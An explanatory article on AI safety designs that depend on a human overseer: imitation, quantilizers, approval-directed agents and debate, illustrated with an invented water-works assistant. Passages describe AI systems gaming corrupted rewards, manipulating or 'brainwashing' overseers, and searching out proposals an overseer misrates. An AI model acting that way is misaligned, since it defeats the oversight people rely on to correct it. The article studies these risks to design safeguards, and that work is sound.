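# What a human overseer is trusted for: actions, judgments or answers to queries

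## Three ways of relying on a human overseer

In research on AI safety, a human overseer is a person or group whose behaviour, ratings or answers a system's designers use as a guide to what the system may safely do. Many proposals for safe AI include an overseer because nobody knows how to specify in code everything a capable system should and should not do, whereas a competent person can often act sensibly, recognise sensible behaviour, or say what to do next. The system's safety then depends on the overseer's reliability.

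Proposals differ considerably in what they need the overseer to be reliable at. Some designs copy what the overseer does, some train a system to produce what the overseer rates highly, and others let a system refer difficult decisions to the overseer. A bus driver who has worked for thirty years without an accident may still be a poor judge of a proposed change to the braking software, and may have little to offer if asked about a mountain road she has never driven. Authors use different words for the overseer (advisor, demonstrator, user, judge), which makes it easy to miss how much their assumptions differ.

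### Policies, rewards and ratings

Most of these designs use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a score. A *policy* is a rule, possibly partly random, for choosing an action in each situation. People have policies in this sense too. For example, an experienced operator who sees the pressure fall will nearly always do one of three or four things, each with some probability. A *reward* is a number that scores a situation or an action, and training changes the policy so that it gets more reward over time.

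A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Their paper, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys 141 papers on how people teach reinforcement learning systems.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became prominent as a way of tuning language models, replaces the true reward, *r*, with an estimate, *r̂*, learned from human judgments. The system produces some behaviour, say two replies to the same request, and a person marks the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to predict what people will prefer. Training then adjusts the system's policy so that its behaviour gets a high *r̂* from the reward model. This yields high *r* only where the two agree on the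 behaviour the policy ends up producing, which may be behaviour that no rater has seen.

### Actions, judgments and answers

When a design includes a human overseer, it helps to ask what the overseer supplies, who picks the cases on which they supply it, and what the system then does with it.

| | What the overseer supplies | Who picks the cases | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in actions** | What they themselves do | Nobody in particular: ordinary work brings them | Copies it, or chooses among things the person might well do |
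| **Trust in judgments** | A rating, a comparison or a verdict | The system, whose search turns up the proposals | Learns to produce whatever rates highly |
| **Trust in answers** | A response to one particular situation | The system, which refers what it finds unfamiliar | Follows the response there, and learns from it |

The survey by Metz and colleagues draws two distinctions that correspond to the first two questions. It separates feedback that evaluates a system from feedback that instructs it, and feedback that people volunteer from feedback that the system requests. It also uses the term "target distribution" for the probabilities with which different pieces of behaviour are shown to the person. The scheme is less useful for the third question because it turns every kind of feedback into a reward signal. A demonstration, for instance, becomes behaviour with a top or near-top score.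 A safety design may instead treat a competent person's willingness to do something as a sign that it is safe enough, without assuming that it is the best thing to do.

Trusting an overseer's actions means assuming that what the overseer tends to do is safe enough to copy or choose from. This assumption suits tasks that people can perform, such as classifying an image or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block, two examples from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Because such cases are ordinary, there is usually a track record to look at. The assumption also ties the system closely to the particular people it learns from. One proposal trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) observes that the safety of this proposal is likely to depend heavily on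 which humans take part and what policy they follow.

People can assess performance on many tasks that they cannot do themselves. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, where a person may be unable to control the robot's joints but still see whether it has turned over. They compare this to the difference between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly. Trusting an overseer's judgments means assuming that the overseer rates proposed actions, answers or arguments correctly enough for a system to train on the ratings. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the broader aim of such work as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon".

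The difficulty is that the reviewer rates what the system's own search produces. Training steers the system away from flaws that the reviewer notices and marks down, but it leaves alone or even rewards the flaws that the reviewer misses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that the mistakes left in AI-generated research will concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. How often a reviewer catches mistakes in human work would then be a poor guide to how often they catch them in the system's work.

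Trust in answers is the assumption that the overseer responds safely in the situations that the system chooses to refer. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the system acts by itself when confident that an action is safe and otherwise hands the decision to an advisor. The advisor therefore sees few cases, and they are not a representative sample. Ideally, situations that are new to the system are routine for the advisor, who has years of knowledge that nobody managed to put into code. But a situation can be new to both, and asking the advisor does not prevent this.

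An error rate is always measured over some set of cases, so it matters a great deal who picks them. The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, such as those humans normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that a trained system's behaviour brings to them. Suppose an overseer is wrong on 1% of natural questions. If training leads the system to draw half its questions from that 1%, the overseer will be wrong half the time without having changed at all. According to the post, developers may not know the natural distribution, although they can always determine the induced one from the trained system's behaviour.

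### Where the designs came from

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly. In a later essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing, he grouped them with imitation learners and with systems that infer what the user would prefer them to do next. He thought the whole family was robust to certain errors, because even a crude model of people is enough to guess that they would neither kill the user nor approve of it. Ryan Carey replied in the comments with an objection that covers much of the disagreement between trusting actions and trusting judgments. He said that Christiano's claim seems true of actions drawn from the range of what humans do, but that a system which optimises over actions could still find an unforeseen and catastrophic one.

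Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, introduced quantilizers in 2015. They limit how far a system may depart from a distribution of acceptable actions. MIRI's *New paper* announcement suggests weighting the actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Vanessa Kosoy's work on delegation revived a setting that Clouse had called "ask for help" in 1997. The work began with *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which assumes an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) and the 2019 paper make less demanding assumptions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, in a 2018 paper.

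### How overseers go wrong

Overseers can fail in at least five ways. A single mistake may fall under more than one of them, but they need different remedies.

*Random error* varies from one occasion to the next. The overseer might misread a dial or press the wrong key, but get it right on another try. Repetition reduces this kind of error. If each reply is right nine times in ten and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three replies is right about 97% of the time. Training on many examples has a similar effect. Irving and colleagues note that a system that learns from human answers can improve on those answers only by removing random errors.

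*Systematic error* recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up, so asking again returns the same wrong answer. *Dodging systematic human errors* treats the overseer as a function *H* that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Random error is scatter around the right answer, and enough samples will reveal that answer. Systematic error puts most of the probability on a wrong answer, and the only way to avoid it is to ask different questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. It was widely accepted in the nineteenth century, so polling more physicists would only have confirmed it. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to overturn the idea.

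One can try to bound such errors without knowing where they are by assuming that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some stated distribution. A commenter on the *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* post asked how anybody could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which helps somewhat in estimating ε if the distribution is known. This is a partial answer at best, because the measured ε will be too low where the most careful team shares the overseer's blind spot.

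An overseer with an excellent average may still commit a *rare disastrous act* that nobody can undo. Kosoy uses the term "trap" for a state from which the lost value can never be recovered. In her simplest illustration, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while another leads to a state that gives 0 forever. Even if the slip into that state is random, later steps cannot average it out.

An overseer fails through *ignorance* when they do their honest best but lack the knowledge the case requires. For example, they may miss a subtle flaw in an answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the same worry about superhuman systems, because people may be unable to efficiently judge these systems' behaviour or their justifications for it. Ignorance often produces systematic error. It is less dangerous when the overseer is aware of it and can decline to answer,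 which a form that requires a rating from 1 to 5 does not allow.

*Corruption* means that someone or something has manipulated the overseer, or altered the channel that carries their input, so that the input no longer reflects their view. An intruder might forge the overseer's messages, or a system might learn to phrase its proposals so that they persuade people regardless of content. In the other four cases the designers at least receive what the person really did or thought, whereas under corruption, consulting the overseer more often just brings in more bad input.

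### Where the lines blur

The three kinds of trust do not always match what the overseer is seen to do. When a system is unsure and asks "may I do this?", the overseer answers by judging a proposal. This design needs the overseer both to cope with unfamiliar situations and to spot what is wrong with a proposal they did not make. In Kosoy's 2019 setting, the advisor answers with an action instead of a verdict. They take over for one step and perform one of the actions available to the system, with the same effect on the world, and the system observes their choice. This still counts as trust in answers, because the system decides when the advisor acts.

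Approval can also be hard to distinguish from instruction. If a system could predict exactly which action its overseer would rate highest, training it on ratings would amount to having it follow instructions. Similarly, a judge in a debate in effect answers whatever question the debaters have steered the argument towards, but debate belongs under trust in judgments because the verdict serves as a reward.

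A division from robotics only partly matches these three. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposes that a human trainer first demonstrate a task, then intervene while the machine practises, then offer critique. Demonstration corresponds to actions and critique to judgments. Intervention is harder to place, since the machine's behaviour creates the situation but the person chooses when to step in. The safety of intervention depends on the person noticing trouble unprompted, and the designer has to decide how the system should interpret silence. Metz and colleagues point out that a system may treat a lack of feedback as agreement, which would be a mistake if the overseer had merely looked away.

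### A water works

The later sections use one invented example. An operator runs a town's water works with the help of an AI assistant that chooses commands, such as opening a valve, starting a pump or raising the chlorine dose. Most bad commands do little harm, perhaps causing an hour of low pressure in a few streets. A very few would be disastrous and irreversible, for example a dose that poisons people before anyone can shut off the supply.

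The operator is good at the job and errs disastrously once in 100,000 cases in each of three roles. When the operator acts, one command in 100,000 is disastrous. When the operator rates commands that the assistant proposes, one rating in 100,000 gives high marks to a disastrous command. When the assistant refers a situation to the operator, one answer in 100,000 leads to disaster. This rate is assumed for the cases that come up in the ordinary running of the works, and a real operator is unlikely to be equally good in all three roles. Using the same rate for all three makes the designs easier to compare, because the risk to the town will still be quite different depending on which design the assistant uses.

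## Proofs about copying and filtering what the overseer does

The simplest way to rely on an overseer's actions is to copy them. Engineers record the situations a competent person faces and the action the person takes in each, then train a system to predict the action from the situation. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form, which uses only the recordings, is called behaviour cloning. A perfect copy would be exactly as safe as the person, so at the water works it would issue one disastrous command in 100,000, as the operator does.

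### How copying errors grow

Real copies are imperfect, and one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a cloned assistant opens the wrong valve. This leads to a pressure reading that isn't in the operator's recordings, because she would not have opened that valve. The recordings don't show what she would do at that reading, so the assistant's next command is more likely to be wrong too.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from these compounding errors grows at most with the square of the task's length. Say the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, the task has *T* steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. The chance that the copy goes off course at some point is then at most *T*ε. Once off course, it may do badly on every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*, so its extra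 loss is at most *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, this bound is 10, whereas 100 unconnected predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do behave this badly. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the partly trained system act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and retrains it on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss is then roughly *uT*ε, where *T* is the task's length and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to *T*. But if the expert can't recover, *u* can be as large as *T* and the improvement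 disappears. DAgger also changes what the designers rely on, because they now have to trust the expert's answers about what to do in situations that the learner's mistakes created.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute how general the problem is. They accept the *T*²ε bound when ε is an error rate per step, but reject the usual conclusion that cloning needs disproportionately many demonstrations for long tasks. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a system for giving low probability to what the expert actually did. Language models train on the same loss. They then consider whole runs instead of steps, and measure the probability that the copy and the expert differ anywhere in a run. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this probability is the same whichever of the two is in control, because the runs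 are identical until the first disagreement. The reward lost by copying is at most a constant times this probability times *R*, the total reward at stake in a run. With *n* demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, this bound shrinks in proportion to *R* log|Π| / *n*. Since *R* is at most *T*, the lost reward grows at most linearly with the length of the task, not quadratically.

The result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's own and the system shares parameters across steps. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic dependence on the task's length returns. The expert must also be consistent, which is a problem because human overseers vary. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert acts partly at random and the task gives reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. No algorithm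 avoids this in the worst case, even one that can question the expert, but cloning does better where the expert's randomness has little effect on the outcome or where mistakes are easy to recover from.

All of these proofs compare the copy with the expert, and none requires the expert to be competent. They also concern average performance, which is a weak guide to rare disasters. An assistant that departed from the operator's choice once in 1,000 commands would look like an excellent copy, but if each of those departures were disastrous, it would be about 100 times as dangerous as she is. The assistant can inherit her safety record only if its copying errors are either rarer than her own disasters or reliably harmless.

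### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Imitation also copies the operator's mediocre decisions. The quantilizer tries to improve on them by adding a filter. It needs a base distribution *D*, where *D(a)* is the probability that the overseer would take action *a*, and a stated goal *U*, which gives each action a score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the definition. Rank the actions by score and work down from the top until the actions collected have a total probability of *q* under *D*. The quantilizer then picks an action *a* with probability *Q(a)*, where:

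- *Q(a) = D(a)/q* if *a* scores above the cut-off,
- *Q(a)* is whatever probability is left over if *a* is the action at the cut-off, and
- *Q(a) = 0* if *a* is below it.

At *q* = 1 this is plain imitation. As *q* approaches zero, the system picks the highest-scoring action among those the overseer might take.

Suppose that on a morning of low pressure the operator would leave the settings alone 60% of the time, start a pump 30% of the time, open a bypass valve 8% of the time and flush a main 2% of the time. The stated goal scores these actions in the opposite order, with flushing highest. With *q* = 0.05, the assistant flushes the main with probability 0.02/0.05, or 40%, and opens the bypass valve the other 60% of the time. It never leaves the settings alone or starts a pump, which are the two things she usually does. Flushing is 20 times as likely as it was for the operator. This factor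 is 1/*q*, the most by which any action's probability can rise. The probability of opening the bypass valve rises by a smaller factor because that action gets only the probability left over after flushing.

So *Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)/q* for every action. Now let *c(a)* be a hidden cost, meaning some harm that the stated goal leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Multiply both sides by *c(a)* and add up over all the actions:

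Σ *Q(a) c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D(a) c(a)*

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times the overseer's own, so at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The argument doesn't depend on what the hidden cost is, so the bound holds even for harms the designers never thought of.

At the water works, an assistant with *q* = 0.01 gives a disastrous command at most once in 1,000 times, compared with once in 100,000 for the operator. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous command scores in the top 1%. If the scores are unrelated to disaster, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000, and if disastrous commands score low enough, it falls to zero. Planning for the worst case is still prudent, because flawed goals often reward extremes. If the goal is to kill bacteria, for example, the highest-scoring dose of chlorine would also poison people, and a system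 that simply maximised the score would choose such a dose every time.

According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way. A quantilizer raises the probability of the best action to its limit, then that of the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. This gives the highest average score possible when no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution.

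### What the filter can and cannot absorb

A quantilizer works well even when many of the overseer's actions are mediocre. If 95% of the overseer's commands are mediocre but the goal ranks them below the rest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 discards them all. It can also tolerate a badly flawed goal, because even a goal that ranks every disaster at the top raises the rate of disaster only by a factor of 1/*q*.

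A *q*-quantilizer does not protect against disasters that are more common than *q*. Suppose a careless operator gives a disastrous command one time in 50. Disasters then make up 2% of the base distribution and could fill the top-scoring 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer would choose one every time. Making *q* smaller improves the score but lowers the rate of disasters that can be tolerated from the overseer.

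A cautious setting of *q* also limits performance. If only one of the operator's commands in 1,000 would fix a burst main, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most a tenth of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) dismisses quantilizers largely for this reason. It argues that they restrict all of a system's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance, and that they are unlikely to be worth using.

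*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more favourable result. In its mathematical model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed goal causes a catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into specifying the goal. An agent with the same flawed goal but tight enough limits can still do better than the present level of performance. These limits are a softer version of the quantilizer's. The two papers are compatible because limiting optimisation gives worse results than an unrestricted system that happens to behave well, but much better results than one that does not.

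### Carey's theorems

Whether a quantilizer is the right choice depends on what the goal leaves out. Carey splits the true value of an action into two parts, *U* + *I*, where *U* is the stated goal and *I* is everything else that matters, negative for hidden harms and positive for hidden benefits. A base distribution is *k-adequate* if the average of *I* over the overseer's actions is at least −*k*. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it. At the water works, the stated goal leaves out "do not poison the town", but the operator's conduct makes that rule clear.

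Carey then asks which strategy has the best worst case across all hidden effects consistent with a given *k*, as if an adversary saw the strategy and then chose which actions are secretly harmful. The answer depends on the range of effects the adversary may use. Here E_D[*U*] and E_Q[*U*] are the average scores of the overseer's actions and the quantilizer's.

| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
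|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizing | E_Q[*U*] − *k*/*q* |
| Benefits of any size, harms of at most *c* | Plain optimisation or imitation, whichever guarantee is higher | max *U* − *c*, or E_D[*U*] − *k* |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Exact imitation | E_D[*U*] − *k* |

When hidden effects can only be harmful, an adversary does the most damage by putting all the harm on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor over the base distribution. A strategy that makes some action 50 times as likely can therefore suffer a hidden loss of 50*k*. The only defence is to limit this factor, and for any given limit the quantilizer gets the highest score. A strategy that ever takes an action the overseer never takes has no guarantee, because the demonstrations place no limit on how harmful that action is. Carey notes that this rules out many methods that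 mix optimisation with imitation, because in a continuous range of actions they tend to settle on a single one.

Modest hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as *b*, the quantilizer's hidden loss can reach *k*/*q* + *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the maximum loss is 10 when *b* is 0 and 28 when *b* is 2. This happens because *k* limits only the average hidden loss of the overseer's actions. Hidden benefits from some of those actions may offset serious harm from others, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

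If hidden benefits can be of any size but harms are limited to *c*, the adversary can make every action the quantilizer keeps as harmful as allowed, and balance the average with large benefits on the actions it discards. The quantilizer then causes the full harm *c*, just as an optimiser would, but gets a lower score. If harms have no limit either, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because any other policy takes some action too often and another too rarely, and the adversary can put an enormous harm on the first and a balancing benefit on the second.

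The case for the quantilizer thus depends on hidden effects being almost entirely harmful. This is plausible for a narrow task, but even the water works could have exceptions. For example, the operator might regularly flush a little-used pipe out of habit, preventing a disease outbreak without anyone knowing of the connection. An assistant that scores commands by their effect on pressure would stop flushing the pipe. Such hidden benefits are much harder to rule out in more open-ended work, where ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences.

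### How much filtering is worth the risk

Even when hidden effects can only be harmful, quantilizing may have a worse guarantee than imitation. Quantilizing guarantees E_Q[*U*] − *k*/*q* and imitation guarantees E_D[*U*] − *k*, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than *k*(1/*q* − 1). Suppose a disaster is as bad as 100,000 hours of low pressure, and the operator causes one per 100,000 commands. Her hidden harm then averages one hour per command (*k* = 1). With *q* = 0.01, the assistant's commands would have to score 99 hours better than hers on average to justify the worst-case risk, and few routine commands could improve on hers by that much. With *q* = 0.5, the required gain is one hour.

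This calculation assumes the worst about how the goal ranks disasters, and designers with good evidence that it ranks them low could reasonably choose a smaller *q*. But it shows why a rare act with unbounded cost is hard to handle. As the cost of a disaster grows, so does *k*, and eventually no improvement in the score is large enough.

People who tolerate a risk may well not tolerate one a hundred times as large, so a defender of quantilizers can't show that *k* is tolerable just by pointing out that the town already lives with the operator's risk. If the cost of a disaster is infinite, the operator's expected cost is infinite too, and the bound on expected cost rules nothing out. The bound on probability is still useful, because it does not depend on how bad the disaster is. Imitation is preferable on that measure, since its probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000, while the quantilizer's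 could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

### Repeated choices

So far the guarantee has covered a single decision. The assistant makes many, and repetition weakens the guarantee in two ways.

When a single command can cause a disaster, the risk grows with each command. Over 1,000 commands, the operator has about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster, while an assistant at the limit of 1 in 1,000 per command has about a 63% chance.

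Filtering raises the risk more for disasters that take several commands, because the factors multiply. Suppose five commands, each harmless alone, together drain the reservoir. For example, one might silence an alarm and another open a valve that the alarm protects. The operator would issue the whole sequence one time in ten million. If the assistant applies a fresh filter of *q* = 0.1 at every step, and each command scores in the top tenth when its turn comes, each becomes ten times as likely. The sequence then becomes 100,000 times as likely, with a probability of 1 in 100. MIRI likewise reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

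One remedy is to filter complete plans once, instead of filtering each command. If the assistant ranks five-command plans and picks from the top tenth, the dangerous sequence becomes at most ten times as likely, so its probability is at most one in a million. This needs a base distribution over entire plans, which is harder to learn than one over single commands, and it gives up most of the benefit of filtering at every step. Filtering more gently at each step does not help much either. To limit the total increase in likelihood to a factor of 100 over 1,000 independent steps, the assistant would have to choose each command from the top 99.5% of the base distribution, which is barely different from copying the operator.

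The bound for each step also takes the base distribution as given. After several filtered choices, the works may be in a state that the operator's own habits rarely lead to, and her record of 1 in 100,000 may not apply there because it comes from ordinary running. Plain imitation has the same problem of drift, but here the filter also selects for unusual behaviour.

### Quantilizing when the reward is corrupt

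*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilizing to a different problem, in which the reward a system observes is wrong in some states. A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and registers the maximum reward, or someone might deceive the supervisor who gives the reward. In the paper's model, true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1.

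Their quantilizer picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, then stays there. It uses no human base distribution. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all states are corrupt and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most *f*/(1 − δ), and any non-corrupt state it picks has a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − *f*/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √*f*, which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √*f*)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the regret can be close to 1 for a system that maximises observed reward, and also for one that maximises its best estimate of the true reward.

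Everitt and colleagues also tried this on a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while a quantilizer with δ = 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good square, the same quantilizer earned 0.05, because the method relies on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

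What the system randomises over also matters. If a single corrupt state can be reached in a great many ways, most high-scoring policies will lead to it, so a random choice among them will usually pick one that does. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by sampling only among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, but they say this version is unsuitable for practical use.

The proof for the simple version assumes that there are no traps, and the system visits every state at least once before it chooses. At the water works, it would have to try every possible dose of chlorine. This kind of quantilizing protects against false rewards but not against irreversible harm. To prevent such harm, the system needs a base distribution that already avoids disastrous actions, and the human overseer is supposed to provide it.

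### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an ordinary optimiser that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits, up to a small constant. Take a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution. About one plan in every 1/*q* is in the top fraction *q*, so the first of these probably appears near position 1/*q*. Writing down its position takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01. An optimiser that could output only a position on the list could therefore do as well as the quantilizer. AI safety researchers have long considered restricting a system's output and have not been satisfied with it as a safeguard, so according to this objection, quantilizers are no better.

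The two systems are equivalent in how well they achieve the goal, but how dangerous they are depends on what is on the list. If the list contains all possible plans, with short descriptions more common than long ones, a few bits may be enough to pick out "write a program that maximises the goal and run it". If the list contains things that the operator might do, the optimiser can only pick the best of roughly 100 of her plans. The chance that 100 of her plans include a disastrous one is at most 100 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the same bound that the quantilizer guarantees. The objection is therefore a good one against quantilizers with a careless base distribution, but it has little force when the base distribution is human.

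MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a system aiming only for good-enough results might build a maximiser to do its work. A quantilizer will avoid this if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution. But operators sometimes hand control to software. If the operator would switch on an automatic optimiser once in 1,000 commands, a 0.01-quantilizer might do so up to a tenth of the time, and the guarantee does not further limit the harm once the optimiser is running. The operator's hidden cost must therefore include the consequences of switching it on.

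### Where the base distribution comes from

Randomness by itself provides little safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules that include quantilizers drawing from a uniform distribution, and argues that such rules tend to seek power. Nearly all the safety has to come from the base distribution, and so from the overseer.

Nobody can directly observe the probabilities of a person's actions. Carey points out that a real system has only a sample of what the person did and only approximates the filtered distribution, so the theorems do not strictly apply to it. He ran experiments on simple games partly for this reason. Filtering also does not correct errors in the model of the overseer. If the model gives disastrous commands a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the limit at *q* = 0.01 becomes 1 in 100. *Quantilization*,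 a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The town also needs a way to check that the operator errs only once in 100,000 commands. A record of 10,000 commands without a disaster would not be enough, because an operator who erred ten times as often as assumed would still produce such a record 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the town would need about 300,000 recorded commands without a disaster, all given under the conditions in which the assistant will work.

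## Proofs about training on what the overseer approves of

Imitation and quantilization keep a system close to what its overseer would do. Approval training removes this limit, because the system can propose things the overseer would never have thought of. The overseer only has to recognise which of them are good.

### Approval-directed agents

In Christiano's proposal, an AI system, Arthur, works for a person, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not need to be able to do the task himself, and rating is often much easier than doing. At the water works, the operator might never come up with a pumping schedule that saves a tenth of the electricity, but she can check that a finished schedule keeps the reservoirs full.

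Hugh's understanding still limits what Arthur can achieve. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would take for a blunder, Arthur plays something else. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects approval to be easier to define than a goal, and safer when something goes wrong. A goal has to give the right result in situations nobody has foreseen, and a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. With approval, Hugh can wait until a situation arises before he rates anything, and he can give high ratings to actions such as reporting a fault. If Hugh rates proposals apathetically and superficially, Christiano expects him to get a half-hearted assistant, not a hostile one, and to notice soon.

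The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because a detour is only a small nuisance, its expected rating rises to 0.99901 and Arthur takes it.

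The 2026 essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains how an approval-directed system could seek high ratings without manipulating the person who gives them. If the system, Arthur, brainwashed its overseer, Hugh, then Hugh would rate the plan highly afterward. But Arthur goes by what Hugh thinks of the plan now, and Hugh would be appalled. The essay also sets out two difficulties that the researcher Abram Demski raised in 2018. A capable system may consider billions of plans, so a learned model of Hugh has to do nearly all of the rating, and its ratings may differ from his. Hugh may also have no useful opinion of a plan that relies on science he has never heard of.

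### How search finds the overseer's mistakes

Judging plans by the overseer's current opinion does not help if she is already wrong about a plan. Suppose one in 100,000 of the assistant's proposed plans is a disaster that she would rate above every sound plan. If the assistant draws *N* plans independently and carries out the one she rates highest, the probability of disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*.

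| Proposals compared | Probability that the winner is a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The operator is equally reliable in every row. The risk grows because one mistaken rating is enough to get a bad proposal chosen, and a longer search gives her more chances to make that mistake. Picking the best of 100 proposals is about as risky as a 0.01-quantilizer in its worst case. But a quantilizer's designers fix the amount of selection in advance, whereas approval training keeps getting better ratings by searching further.

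These figures assume that the operator rates the disaster strictly highest. If she just fails to see anything wrong with it, it may tie with 999 harmless commands, and choosing at random among the tied commands would pick it one time in 1,000. Such ties are likely on a routine morning, when many commands deserve the top rating. But a hard problem may have no good solution available, and then a proposal that seems to solve it because of a hidden flaw will be rated above the others.

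The reason for the mistaken rating matters too. Suppose that 1% of proposals are disasters and the operator gives top marks to one in 1,000 of these, so that one proposal in 100,000 is again a disaster with top marks. If these ratings are slips, she can rate everything twice and keep only what gets top marks both times. The chance that the top-rated of 100,000 proposals is a disaster then falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But if she makes the mistake because she does not know that two chemicals react in the pipes, her second rating will match her first, and the chance stays at 63%.

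A learned model of the operator adds its own mistakes. If one proposal in 1,000 is a disaster that the model rates highest, a search over 1,000 proposals has a 63% chance of picking a disaster.

Readers raised a version of this objection to Christiano's proposal, arguing that a search over all actions would find one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process generating the proposals, but that even a dumb generator will turn up actions he misjudges if the search goes on long enough.

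As another safeguard, Christiano's essay suggests applying approval to Arthur's reasoning as well as his actions. Arthur would take each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings. One critic thought this only moved Hugh's errors from his ratings of actions to his ratings of reasoning. The safeguard also requires developers to control how a system reasons, whereas ordinary training selects mainly for results. Christiano at first doubted that a search which judges systems only by their behaviour could produce an approval-directed agent. He later decided it probably could, but still treated it as an unsolved problem.

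### Debate

Debate tries to make the overseer notice what she would otherwise miss by rewarding a second AI system for pointing it out. In the basic game:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

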